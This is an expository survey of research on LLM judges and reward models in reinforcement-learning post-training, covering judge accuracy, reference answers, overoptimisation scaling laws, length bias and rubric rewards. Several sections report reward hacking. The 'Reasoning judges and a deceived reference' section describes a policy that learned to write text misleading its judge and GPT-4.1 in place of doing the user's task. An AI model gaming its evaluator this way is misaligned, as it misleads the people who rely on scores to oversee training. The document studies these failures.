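JudgeBench gives each judge an overall score. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) split their questions by whether the judge could answer them itself. They worked with finance professionals to write 160 business and finance questions, each with a reference solution checked at least twice. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts under a particular reporting standard. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench after correcting its reference answers, 15 of which were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

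Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 answers. Krumdick and colleagues paired correct answers with incorrect ones and tested five of the models as judges, taking the majority of five verdicts to reduce noise. The table shows the judges' agreement with the analysts on these pairs, measured by Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert reference |
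|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

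If the correct answer comes first in half of the pairs, a κ of 0.78 means that GPT-4o picked the correct answer about 89% of the time, and a κ of 0.30 means about 65%. An average over all questions hides this drop, especially when the judge can answer most of the questions.

Questions that a model gets wrong also tend to be harder, and hard questions might be difficult for anyone to grade. The expert references suggest that difficulty explains only part of the drop, and that GPT-4o had mainly lacked the correct answer. With a reference, its agreement on the questions it had got wrong rose from 0.30 to 0.83, close to its 0.92 on the others. These figures may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the analysts had the same references when they marked the answers, so an error in a reference would have misled both them and the judge.

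Writing their own reference answers helped all five judges on questions they could answer, but on questions they got wrong, it lowered agreement for four and made no difference for Phi-4. The instruction to solve the problem first, which raised GPT-4o's score on JudgeBench, can therefore make judging worse when the judge gets the problem wrong, because it will mark down correct answers that differ from its own solution.

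### Is checking easier than producing?

The opposing argument is that a judge can check an answer without being able to produce one. Most people can tell whether a completed sudoku is correct even if they could not have solved it. If open-ended tasks are similar, a weak judge could supervise a much stronger policy.

Suppose a policy gives $x \ln x - x$ as the integral of $\ln x$. Finding this integral takes integration by parts, but a judge can check it by differentiating, without an answer key or the ability to find the integral. The derivative of $x \ln x$ is $\ln x + 1$ and the derivative of $-x$ is $-1$, so the sum is $\ln x$, as required. If the policy had given $x \ln x + x$, the derivative would be $\ln x + 2$, which would show that the answer was wrong.

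A 5,000-word essay on the causes of the First World War takes days to research and write but less than an hour to read. Checking whether it addresses the question and argues consistently is easier than writing it. Checking the facts takes longer. If the essay contains 100 dates, quotations and figures, and each takes three minutes to look up, the checks take five hours. Omissions are even harder to catch, because to notice that the essay ignores the Balkan Wars, the judge must know that they belong in it, which is much of what the writer needed to know.

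The third case is a medical answer with a tenfold error in a child's dose. To catch it, the judge has to know the correct dose or look it up in a table, which takes seconds. Neither the answer's wording nor an operation like differentiation would reveal the error.

So the argument holds only when an answer can be checked without outside knowledge. Many open-ended answers mix content that can be checked this way with content that cannot, and a judge that is good at assessing the first kind may miss faults in the second.

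Tan and colleagues tested the argument by having four models both solve the JudgeBench questions and judge the pairs. For three of them, the overall solving and judging scores differed by no more than about two points, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 40.3% at solving and 47.1% at judging. In mathematics, all four were better at judging than solving, with GPT-4o scoring 75.0% at judging and 58.9% at solving. In programming, all four were worse at judging, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, compared with 88.1% at solving. The judges read the programs but did not run them.

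A judge that guesses scores 25%, but a solver that guesses can score as little as 10% on the multiple-choice questions, so equal scores do not mean equal difficulty. GPT-4o's solving score was also bound to be near the middle because the benchmark kept only questions the model answered inconsistently. Still, the results show that judging has no large, general advantage over solving on these questions, which lends some support to the premise behind Dorner and colleagues' limit on how many labels can be saved.

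### Problems a judge can solve and still misjudge

Being able to solve a problem does not guarantee a correct verdict either. GPT-4's error on the elementary mathematics problem that it had solved correctly was an early example. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, measured how often this happens. Their solve-to-judge gap is the probability

$$P(j = 0 \mid s = 1)$$

where $s = 1$ means that the model solves a problem and $j = 0$ that it picks the worse of two answers to that problem. Across several models the gap ranged from 14.9% to 35.2%. In a separate test it averaged 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where a coin toss would give 50%. The small model was using little of its ability to solve these problems when it judged answers to them.

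Lucky guesses account for part of this figure. The gap was widest, at 44.5%, on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where a model can guess the right answer. But it was still 33.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems without multiple-choice options. Sun and colleagues found that models solve problems less well while judging than while answering, perhaps because the two answers they are judging distract them. When the prompt included the correct answer, judging accuracy rose to around 95% for all the models.

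Sun and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its own solution before giving a verdict. They rewarded the model with half a point each for a correct solution and a correct verdict. They report a 16.2% reduction in the gap, compared with 6.9% when they rewarded only the verdict. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 72.7%. For creative writing and other tasks without an answer key, a separate reward model scored the judge's own attempt, so any bias in that reward model could pass into the judge.

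Part of the judge-capability bottleneck is therefore a failure to use ability the judge already has. Training can reduce that part, but it cannot help with questions the judge has no means of answering.

### Missing ability and missing information

A judge may also fail because it lacks the material it needs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied only what the judge could see. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they do not give the cost, although one gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only this cautious, well-written reply approved it all three times, but found the error as soon as it saw the passages.

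Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 300 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators had marked the errors. Each model judged the answers with and without the source passages. The judges were scored by F1, which combines the share of marked errors a judge finds with the share of its error reports that are correct. The strongest judge scored 0.217 without the source, and a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with it. The pattern was similar on 1,100 factual claims from another collection, where chance is 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 on the claim alone and between 0.775 and 0.795 with the source document. List prices for the three models differ by a factor of 10 to 17, so on these tasks supplying the source document was a better use of money than paying for a stronger judge.

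Judging ability still matters when the judge has the source. On RAGTruth, the three judges' scores with the source ranged from 0.336 to 0.476, a wider spread than without it. On long-document summaries, the source raised a judge's score only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge could not use so much text. When given only the sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors but made slightly more false accusations.

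The paper tests only three judges, two of them from the same tier, and no person checked the scoring. In a larger RAGTruth comparison that used other scoring methods, giving judges the source raised error detection by 26 percentage points under one rule for matching complaints to marked errors, but lowered it by 3 points under a stricter rule. The F1 comparison does not depend on this choice of rule because it follows RAGTruth's own scoring method. Kumar and colleagues recorded 83 predictions in advance and tested 81, of which 32 met the thresholds they had set. They kept those records in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm the dates.

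### When a reference answer misleads

Giving the judge a good answer to compare with might also help on open-ended tasks, given the gains from expert references in *No Free Labels*, but Kumar and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how many good answers exist. On questions with one correct answer, a judge with the reference scored 0.919, compared with 0.852 for a judge with the relevant background text and 0.645 for a judge with neither. Part of the reference's advantage comes from the fact that a correct answer repeats it.

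News summaries gave the opposite result. The judge scored 0.565 with the summary alone, 0.769 with the original article, and 0.552 with a human-written reference summary in place of the article. Adding the reference to the article lowered the score to 0.618. The share of correct sentences that the judge flagged as errors rose from 31% to 70%. Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, and the judge treated a true statement as unsupported because the reference did not mention it.

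This result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries, but the explanation applies to many open-ended tasks. For the nurse considering law school, a model answer that recommends accepting the offer could lead a judge to mark down a sound case for declining. The salary and tuition figures behind the model answer would help the judge check either recommendation.

References also need checking. Krumdick and colleagues found that a slightly wrong reference can be worse than none because it leads judges to reject correct answers. An unrelated reference did not have this effect. Once people had confirmed that GPT-4o's references were correct, those references worked about as well as ones written by experts. A developer can therefore pay experts to verify answers rather than write them, which is presumably cheaper.

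### From wrong verdicts to wrong rewards

Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers in response to a judge's comments. On a test of following instructions, when the judge saw the response but not the instruction, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% after one revision. Asking the models to revise without giving comments raised it to 87%. A judge that saw the request but not its specific requirements lowered the share by nearly as much as one that saw no instruction. This shows that a judge's mistakes can make answers worse when a model acts on them, but it is not evidence about reinforcement learning, because no model's weights changed.

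The effect of such mistakes on reinforcement learning depends on whether they are random or consistent, which accuracy does not measure. Suppose two judges each pick the better answer in 65% of pairs. The first is reliably right on 30% of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its random picks tend to cancel out, so the policy learns slowly from the 30%. The second is reliably right on 65% of the questions and consistently wrong on the other 35%. The policy learns faster from the questions this judge gets right, but it also learns errors from the ones it gets wrong.

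The evidence points more towards guessing than towards firm errors. The judges in *No Free Labels* were close to chance or somewhat above it on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves, and Xu and colleagues found that verdicts depend more on the order of the answers when tasks are hard. But these are averages over fixed answers, and firm errors in both directions can also produce an average near chance.

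Open-ended answers add further uncertainty when there is no answer key to check them against. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, which was graded against a key. On the written part, another model's grades diverged substantially from those of the human examiners. The examiners were experienced members of the chamber and judges, so their grades are probably more reliable, but without a key nobody can count how many of the disagreements were the model's mistakes.

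Known-answer tests identify questions on which a judge's verdict is a poor guide to correctness, and they show that giving the judge a relevant fact or source document can make its verdicts much more informative. They don't measure how much a policy loses when its judge is weak, or whether a judge weaker than the policy can still improve it. Both depend on how often training reaches the questions the judge grades poorly and what the policy learns from them, so researchers can measure these effects only by training policies with different judges.

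## Training experiments with reward models and LLM judges

The training score usually rises whether or not the answers improve, so a training experiment also needs a reference score to measure their quality. Researchers have to measure quality at many points in many runs, and human grading would be very expensive, so they usually take the reference score from another model. The results are only as reliable as that model.

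### Small reward models measured against a large one

The design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. The label always favoured the answer that the model scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used each one to improve a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters. At each stage they recorded the small model's score as the proxy reward and the large model's score as the reference. Because the large model had produced all the labels, any gap between the two scores came from what the small model had failed to learn.

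Gao and colleagues plotted both scores against the policy's distance from its starting point, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$, the square root of the divergence that appears in the formal models. The reference score rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning with PPO produced different curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

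$R$ is the gain in the reference score over the starting policy, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score improves early on, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The second curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and the gain there is $\beta d$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $\log d = 1.5$, a distance of about 4.5, and the gain is about 1.8. If training continues, the gain falls to zero at a distance of 12.2, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was at the start. Lowering $\beta$ by a sixth, to one third, moves the peak to a distance of 7.4 and raises the gain there to about 2.5. Larger reward models had this kind of effect in the reinforcement learning runs, where $\beta$ fell smoothly as reward model size increased and $\alpha$ hardly changed.

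Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit alone. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at the origin, so it cannot hold for very small distances.

Random error in the proxy reward would not by itself produce the fall. Suppose true quality $X$ and the noise $Z$ are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. An answer with a proxy reward of $\hat{x}$ then has an expected quality of

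$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, harder optimisation still raises true reward, but only by half as much as it raises proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, and the policy then keeps lengthening its answers past the point where longer is better.

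A KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy made training settle closer to that policy but did not raise the reference score at any given distance from it, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one and peaked at almost the same distance.

These results are now history in two respects. The first is data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, but they found no clean law for larger amounts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

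$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. With a reference model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that the distance a developer lets the policy move should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and that extra data soon adds little. If $K$ is not the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 25%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed policy, so it is uncertain how well it describes a policy that GRPO updates.

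Second, Gao and colleagues wrote that their policies were not powerful enough to actively manipulate the reward model, and that the curves might no longer hold once policies could. Experiments with LLM judges have since produced such a case.

### How much of the gain was length

A falling reference score shows that a policy has exploited its reward model, but not which feature it exploited. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the contribution of one feature, length, in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three preference datasets: WebGPT (people's choices between long answers to questions), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (artificially generated dialogue).

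They sorted answers from before and after training into groups of similar length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared the rewards within each group. Any gain inside a group cannot come from length. The rest of the gain comes from the policy moving to longer answers, which the reward model scored higher. They also trained policies on a reward with no measure of quality at all,

$$R^{*}(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

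which is highest when answer $y$ has the target length $L$. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, then compared each trained policy with the starting one.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before → after ordinary training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
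| Win rate over the starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Training with the learned reward models worked hardly better than training with a word count as the reward. The 2.0% figure is the least certain, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15.1%. Stack's share is higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

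The simulated annotators might simply prefer long answers, which would inflate both win rates. Singhal and colleagues checked this by picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained policy. On WebGPT, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained only on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training on length had therefore changed something besides length that the annotators liked. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy lengthened its answers by adding description. But on Stack, the longest of eight won 57%, so length alone may explain the result there.

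None of the remedies tested for length bias worked on all three datasets. The best result came from balancing the Stack preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting policy's, and beat the ordinarily trained policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time. On RLCD, the reward still had a 0.62 correlation with length after balancing.

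Later reward models depend less on length. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model still tended to raise the reward by lengthening answers, while a 72-billion-parameter model kept length much more stable and produced better policies. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The paper examines methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the reference, the reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these methods too.

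### LLM judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to LLM judges. Their reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a broad mixture of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. These scores provided about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges built from Qwen3 models.

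Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of judge. The judges without reasoning, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output gpt-oss-120b's score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, first learned to reproduce its written reasoning as well as its score, a step known as distillation. GRPO then rewarded them for coming close to the reference score $s$ with their own score $\hat{s}$:

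$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

A judge that gives a 7 where the reference judge gave a 9 receives a reward of about 0.95. The second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their output in the right format, which they had failed to do 5% to 10% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then used each judge to train policies with GRPO, with eight rollouts per prompt, for up to 1,200 steps. The starting policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 returns 7.4, so two answers that would both have received a 7 can get different rewards. The reference judge scored the policies on 1,000 prompts not used in training.

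All the policies trained with judges that didn't reason ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. Larger judges generally delayed the collapse and raised the peak before it, as larger reward models had in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A KL penalty again failed to help. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, and the policy exploited the judge at all four.

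A later experiment supports the benefit of size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among judges that gave only an answer, the largest produced the best policy. Among those that reasoned first, the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one, with a peak rating of 1507 against 1451, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons.

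### Reasoning judges and a deceived reference

The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters appeared to solve the problem. Their policies also reached almost the maximum score from their own judges, but this time the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, and stayed high. A developer who saw only these curves would conclude that a judge with 4 billion parameters had produced an excellent policy.

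Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had learned to write text that misled the judge into giving a high score, and it consistently did this instead of carrying out the user's request. gpt-oss-120b already had instructions to give very low marks to answers written to manipulate the score. These instructions failed, as did several rewritten versions aimed at this behaviour.

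The deception also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. In the creative writing part, the policy scored 89.6%, between o3 at 92.4% and DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%, although it started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On the benchmark's hard prompts, mostly open-ended software and mathematics questions, it scored 39.1%. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference in starting models.

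Pairwise judging gave an even more misleading result. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared rollouts in pairs, and rewarded each rollout by its share of wins. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8%. Those figures include the benchmark's adjustment for length and formatting, without which the policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%. Its answers contained text that misled GPT-4.1.

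The slow early rise in scores under reasoning judges may partly reflect better answers, but the scores come from the same reference judge that later failed, so they cannot confirm this. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, offers weak evidence of a benefit. Policies trained with it eventually declined in gpt-oss-120b's scores, but they peaked higher and fell less than policies trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

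### Distillation, rubrics and reasoning effort

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time to find out what produced the high reference scores. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between each judge and gpt-oss-120b on 738 fixed examples, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column shows how gpt-oss-120b scored the policies trained with each judge.

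| Judge | Agreement | Policies' reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | rises, then collapses |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | rises, then collapses |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 0.851 | rises, then collapses |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 0.859 | rises to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 0.860 | rises, then collapses |
| 8B, low-effort reasoning | 0.799 | falls back more than with medium effort |
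| 8B, medium-effort reasoning | 0.860 | better than low effort, below high effort |
| 8B, high-effort reasoning | 0.893 | rises to a high level |

Distillation, which trained a judge to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, made the clearest difference. Two reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters differed by less than 0.01 in agreement, but only the distilled one produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. The original Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without further training, produced only limited improvement.

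Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics did not stop policies from exploiting it. Gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the judge received the list during both its own training and the policies' training. The criteria raised agreement from 0.417 to 0.609 for an untrained Qwen3-14B, but by only 0.019 for the trained judge. The judge gave a single overall score, so the test does not rule out that scoring each criterion separately could prevent this exploitation.

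Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b reason at low, medium or high effort and distilled each version into an 8-billion-parameter judge. They kept low- and medium-effort examples only when their scores matched the high-effort scores, so the judges learned from the same verdicts with different amounts of reasoning. More effort gave better results, although the low-effort judge also trained on about a quarter fewer examples.

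Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the reasoning of the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, is essential because supervising the process provides more detail than a final score. But a judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also acquire its weaknesses, and a policy that exploits one of them will then get high scores from both. A judge trained on scores alone would have different weaknesses, so exploiting them would not raise the reference judge's score. If so, both kinds of judge led to reward hacking, but gpt-oss-120b could detect it only when the judge was trained on scores alone. Imitation does not fully explain the results, however, because the success extended to GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training.

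### Agreement on fixed answers as a guide to training

Whichever reading is right, agreement on fixed answers did not predict the outcome. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more than the 4-billion reasoning judge did (0.878 against 0.859), but its policies' reference scores collapsed and those of the 4-billion judge's policies did not. With rubrics, its agreement was also higher than the 8-billion reasoning judge's. A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have ended up with policies that gpt-oss-120b scored very low.

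Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found the same mismatch with judges that had not learned from a common reference. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a specialised reasoning judge, chose the better answer almost equally often on HelpSteer3 (74.1% and 74.7%), RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5%) and PPE-Preference (65.2% and 65.1%). They used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions, and the training reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on benchmarks of general ability, science, programming and instruction-following, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, even though its judge was more than twice as large.

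Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' reasons. In their example, a user describes a presentation that went badly, and a judge correctly prefers the kinder reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. An ordinary test would count this verdict as correct, but in training the same judge would also reward unkind replies that use bullet points. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B for 40.0%, and the gap was similar or larger on the other two tests. Lai and colleagues then trained judges to match sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. On HelpSteer3, a 14-billion-parameter judge trained this way gave unsound reasons for 29.2% of its correct verdicts, compared with 46.9% after training on verdicts alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 76.3% and 75.5% respectively. They report consistent gains in the policies trained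 with the improved judges.

However, a judge's written reason is not always the real cause of its verdict. Gemini 3 Pro also both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them, so a valid reason missing from its explanations could count as unsound. Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's decisions against human annotators, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

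How developers turn verdicts into rewards may be another cause. In *RRC*, generative reward models ranked fixed answers clearly better than models that output a score, but most of that advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning. Developers usually have the judge compare each rollout with one reference answer, and use the judge's probability of preferring the rollout as the reward. After the judge reasons to a verdict, that probability is often close to 0 or 1. Two rollouts that both beat the reference answer then get nearly the same reward, even if one is much better.

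*RRC* replaces this probability with a ranking. In one version, the judge compares the rollouts with each other, and each rollout earns a reward in proportion to its number of wins. If the best of four rollouts beats the other three and the second beats two, they earn 3 and 2, so their rewards still reflect the difference between them. Ranking raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 35.8% to 41.3%, and on Arena-Hard-V2 from 8.0% to 11.2%. Part of the mismatch can therefore come from discarding information the judge has already produced. Both benchmarks rely on LLM judges, which makes the size of the gain less certain.

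Fixed tests are still useful for rejecting bad judges. *RewardBench 2* (2025) treats accuracy on its benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning, and finds it a better guide for best-of-N selection than for reinforcement learning. This fits the fact that best-of-N chooses among answers the starting policy already writes, which resemble the test answers more closely than what the policy writes after 1,000 updates. *Nemotron-Cascade* likewise reports that better RewardBench scores did not always mean better policies, and that a reward model's vulnerability to hacking mattered more.

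### Errors that the two judges share

The comparison between a proxy reward and a reference score has a limit that follows from the equation for a biased judge. Each score is the sum of true quality, bias and noise. If $J_p$ is the training judge's score and $J_{\text{ref}}$ the reference judge's, then, noise aside,

$$J_p - J_{\text{ref}} = B_p - B_{\text{ref}}$$

Subtracting one judge's score from the other's cancels out true quality and leaves only the difference between their biases. If an answer deserves a 2 and both judges give it a 9, each has a bias of +7 and the difference is zero. The two score curves then rise together as the policy learns to write more such answers. A gap between the curves is good evidence that at least one judge is wrong, but the absence of a gap is weak evidence that both are right.

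Gao and colleagues avoided this difficulty by defining the reference score as the truth. This is legitimate for studying how a small reward model falls short of a large one, and they acknowledge that it leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. It becomes a problem when researchers use the reference score as evidence that a policy has improved.

Gpt-oss-120b also sometimes reached correct verdicts on ordinary answers for unsound reasons. In tests by Lai and colleagues, it picked the better answer on HelpSteer3 76.5% of the time, but its reasons were unsound in 37.9% of those cases. That share was 16.2% on RewardBench 2 and 40.7% on PPE-Preference. For GPT-5 with reasoning, the shares were 11.7% on HelpSteer3, 3.4% on RewardBench 2 and 6.9% on PPE-Preference, so a stronger reference judge might have been harder to mislead. Liu and colleagues did not test a stronger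 judge in their training runs, and GPT-4.1, which they used on Arena-Hard-V2, is now an old model.

Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges or prompts, training on misleading outputs, and changing the judge regularly. Combining judges helps only if they make different errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained policies on mathematics problems with known answers and found that the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. Zhou also found that a panel requiring three model families to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

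In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people found the failure by reading a sample of the answers. That was enough because the answers plainly did not do what the user had asked. Human readers are a weaker safeguard when a bad answer looks good, as in the reading task of Wen and colleagues, where evaluators approved most of the trained policies' wrong answers.

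## Training experiments with rubrics

Rubrics are meant to make judging easier by replacing a single question about overall quality with many small yes-or-no questions. For example, a judge should find it easier to check whether an answer about a child's fever states how long to wait between doses than to decide whether the answer is good, and elegant prose shouldn't affect the result of that check. If this is right, even a small, cheap judge could supply a reliable reward.

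### The reported gains

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Larger OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged the rollouts. Compared with training on a plain score from 1 to 10, the best rubric method achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

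The best method showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score, which worked better than a weighted sum of separate yes-or-no verdicts. The result is therefore stronger evidence for telling the judge what matters than for dividing the judgement into small parts.

A smaller experiment with 3,500 prompts compares rubrics with reference answers. The policy trained on plain scores reached 23.9% on HealthBench. Giving the judge a reference answer raised this by about eight points, to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer raised it about as much, to 32.0%. A rubric written from a reference answer raised it by twelve points, to 35.9%, about the same as a rubric written by people (34.8%).

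GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, which may have inflated the gains there. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has an answer key, but it does not measure the quality of open-ended answers.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used different judges for training and checking. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric from a public collection. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which Liu and colleagues had used as their reference judge, and kept all other settings the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the policies' answers against the same criteria.

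On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. When GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, was used for training, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

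To measure how much of a policy's progress was false, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_{k} w_k\, N_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion as met now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members mark it as not met. If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

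With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies did not avoid the problem. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

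Part of the rise may come from the judge's random errors rather than from the policy getting better at misleading the judge. Once a policy stops improving, few real gains remain to be credited, so random errors make up a larger share of the new credits.

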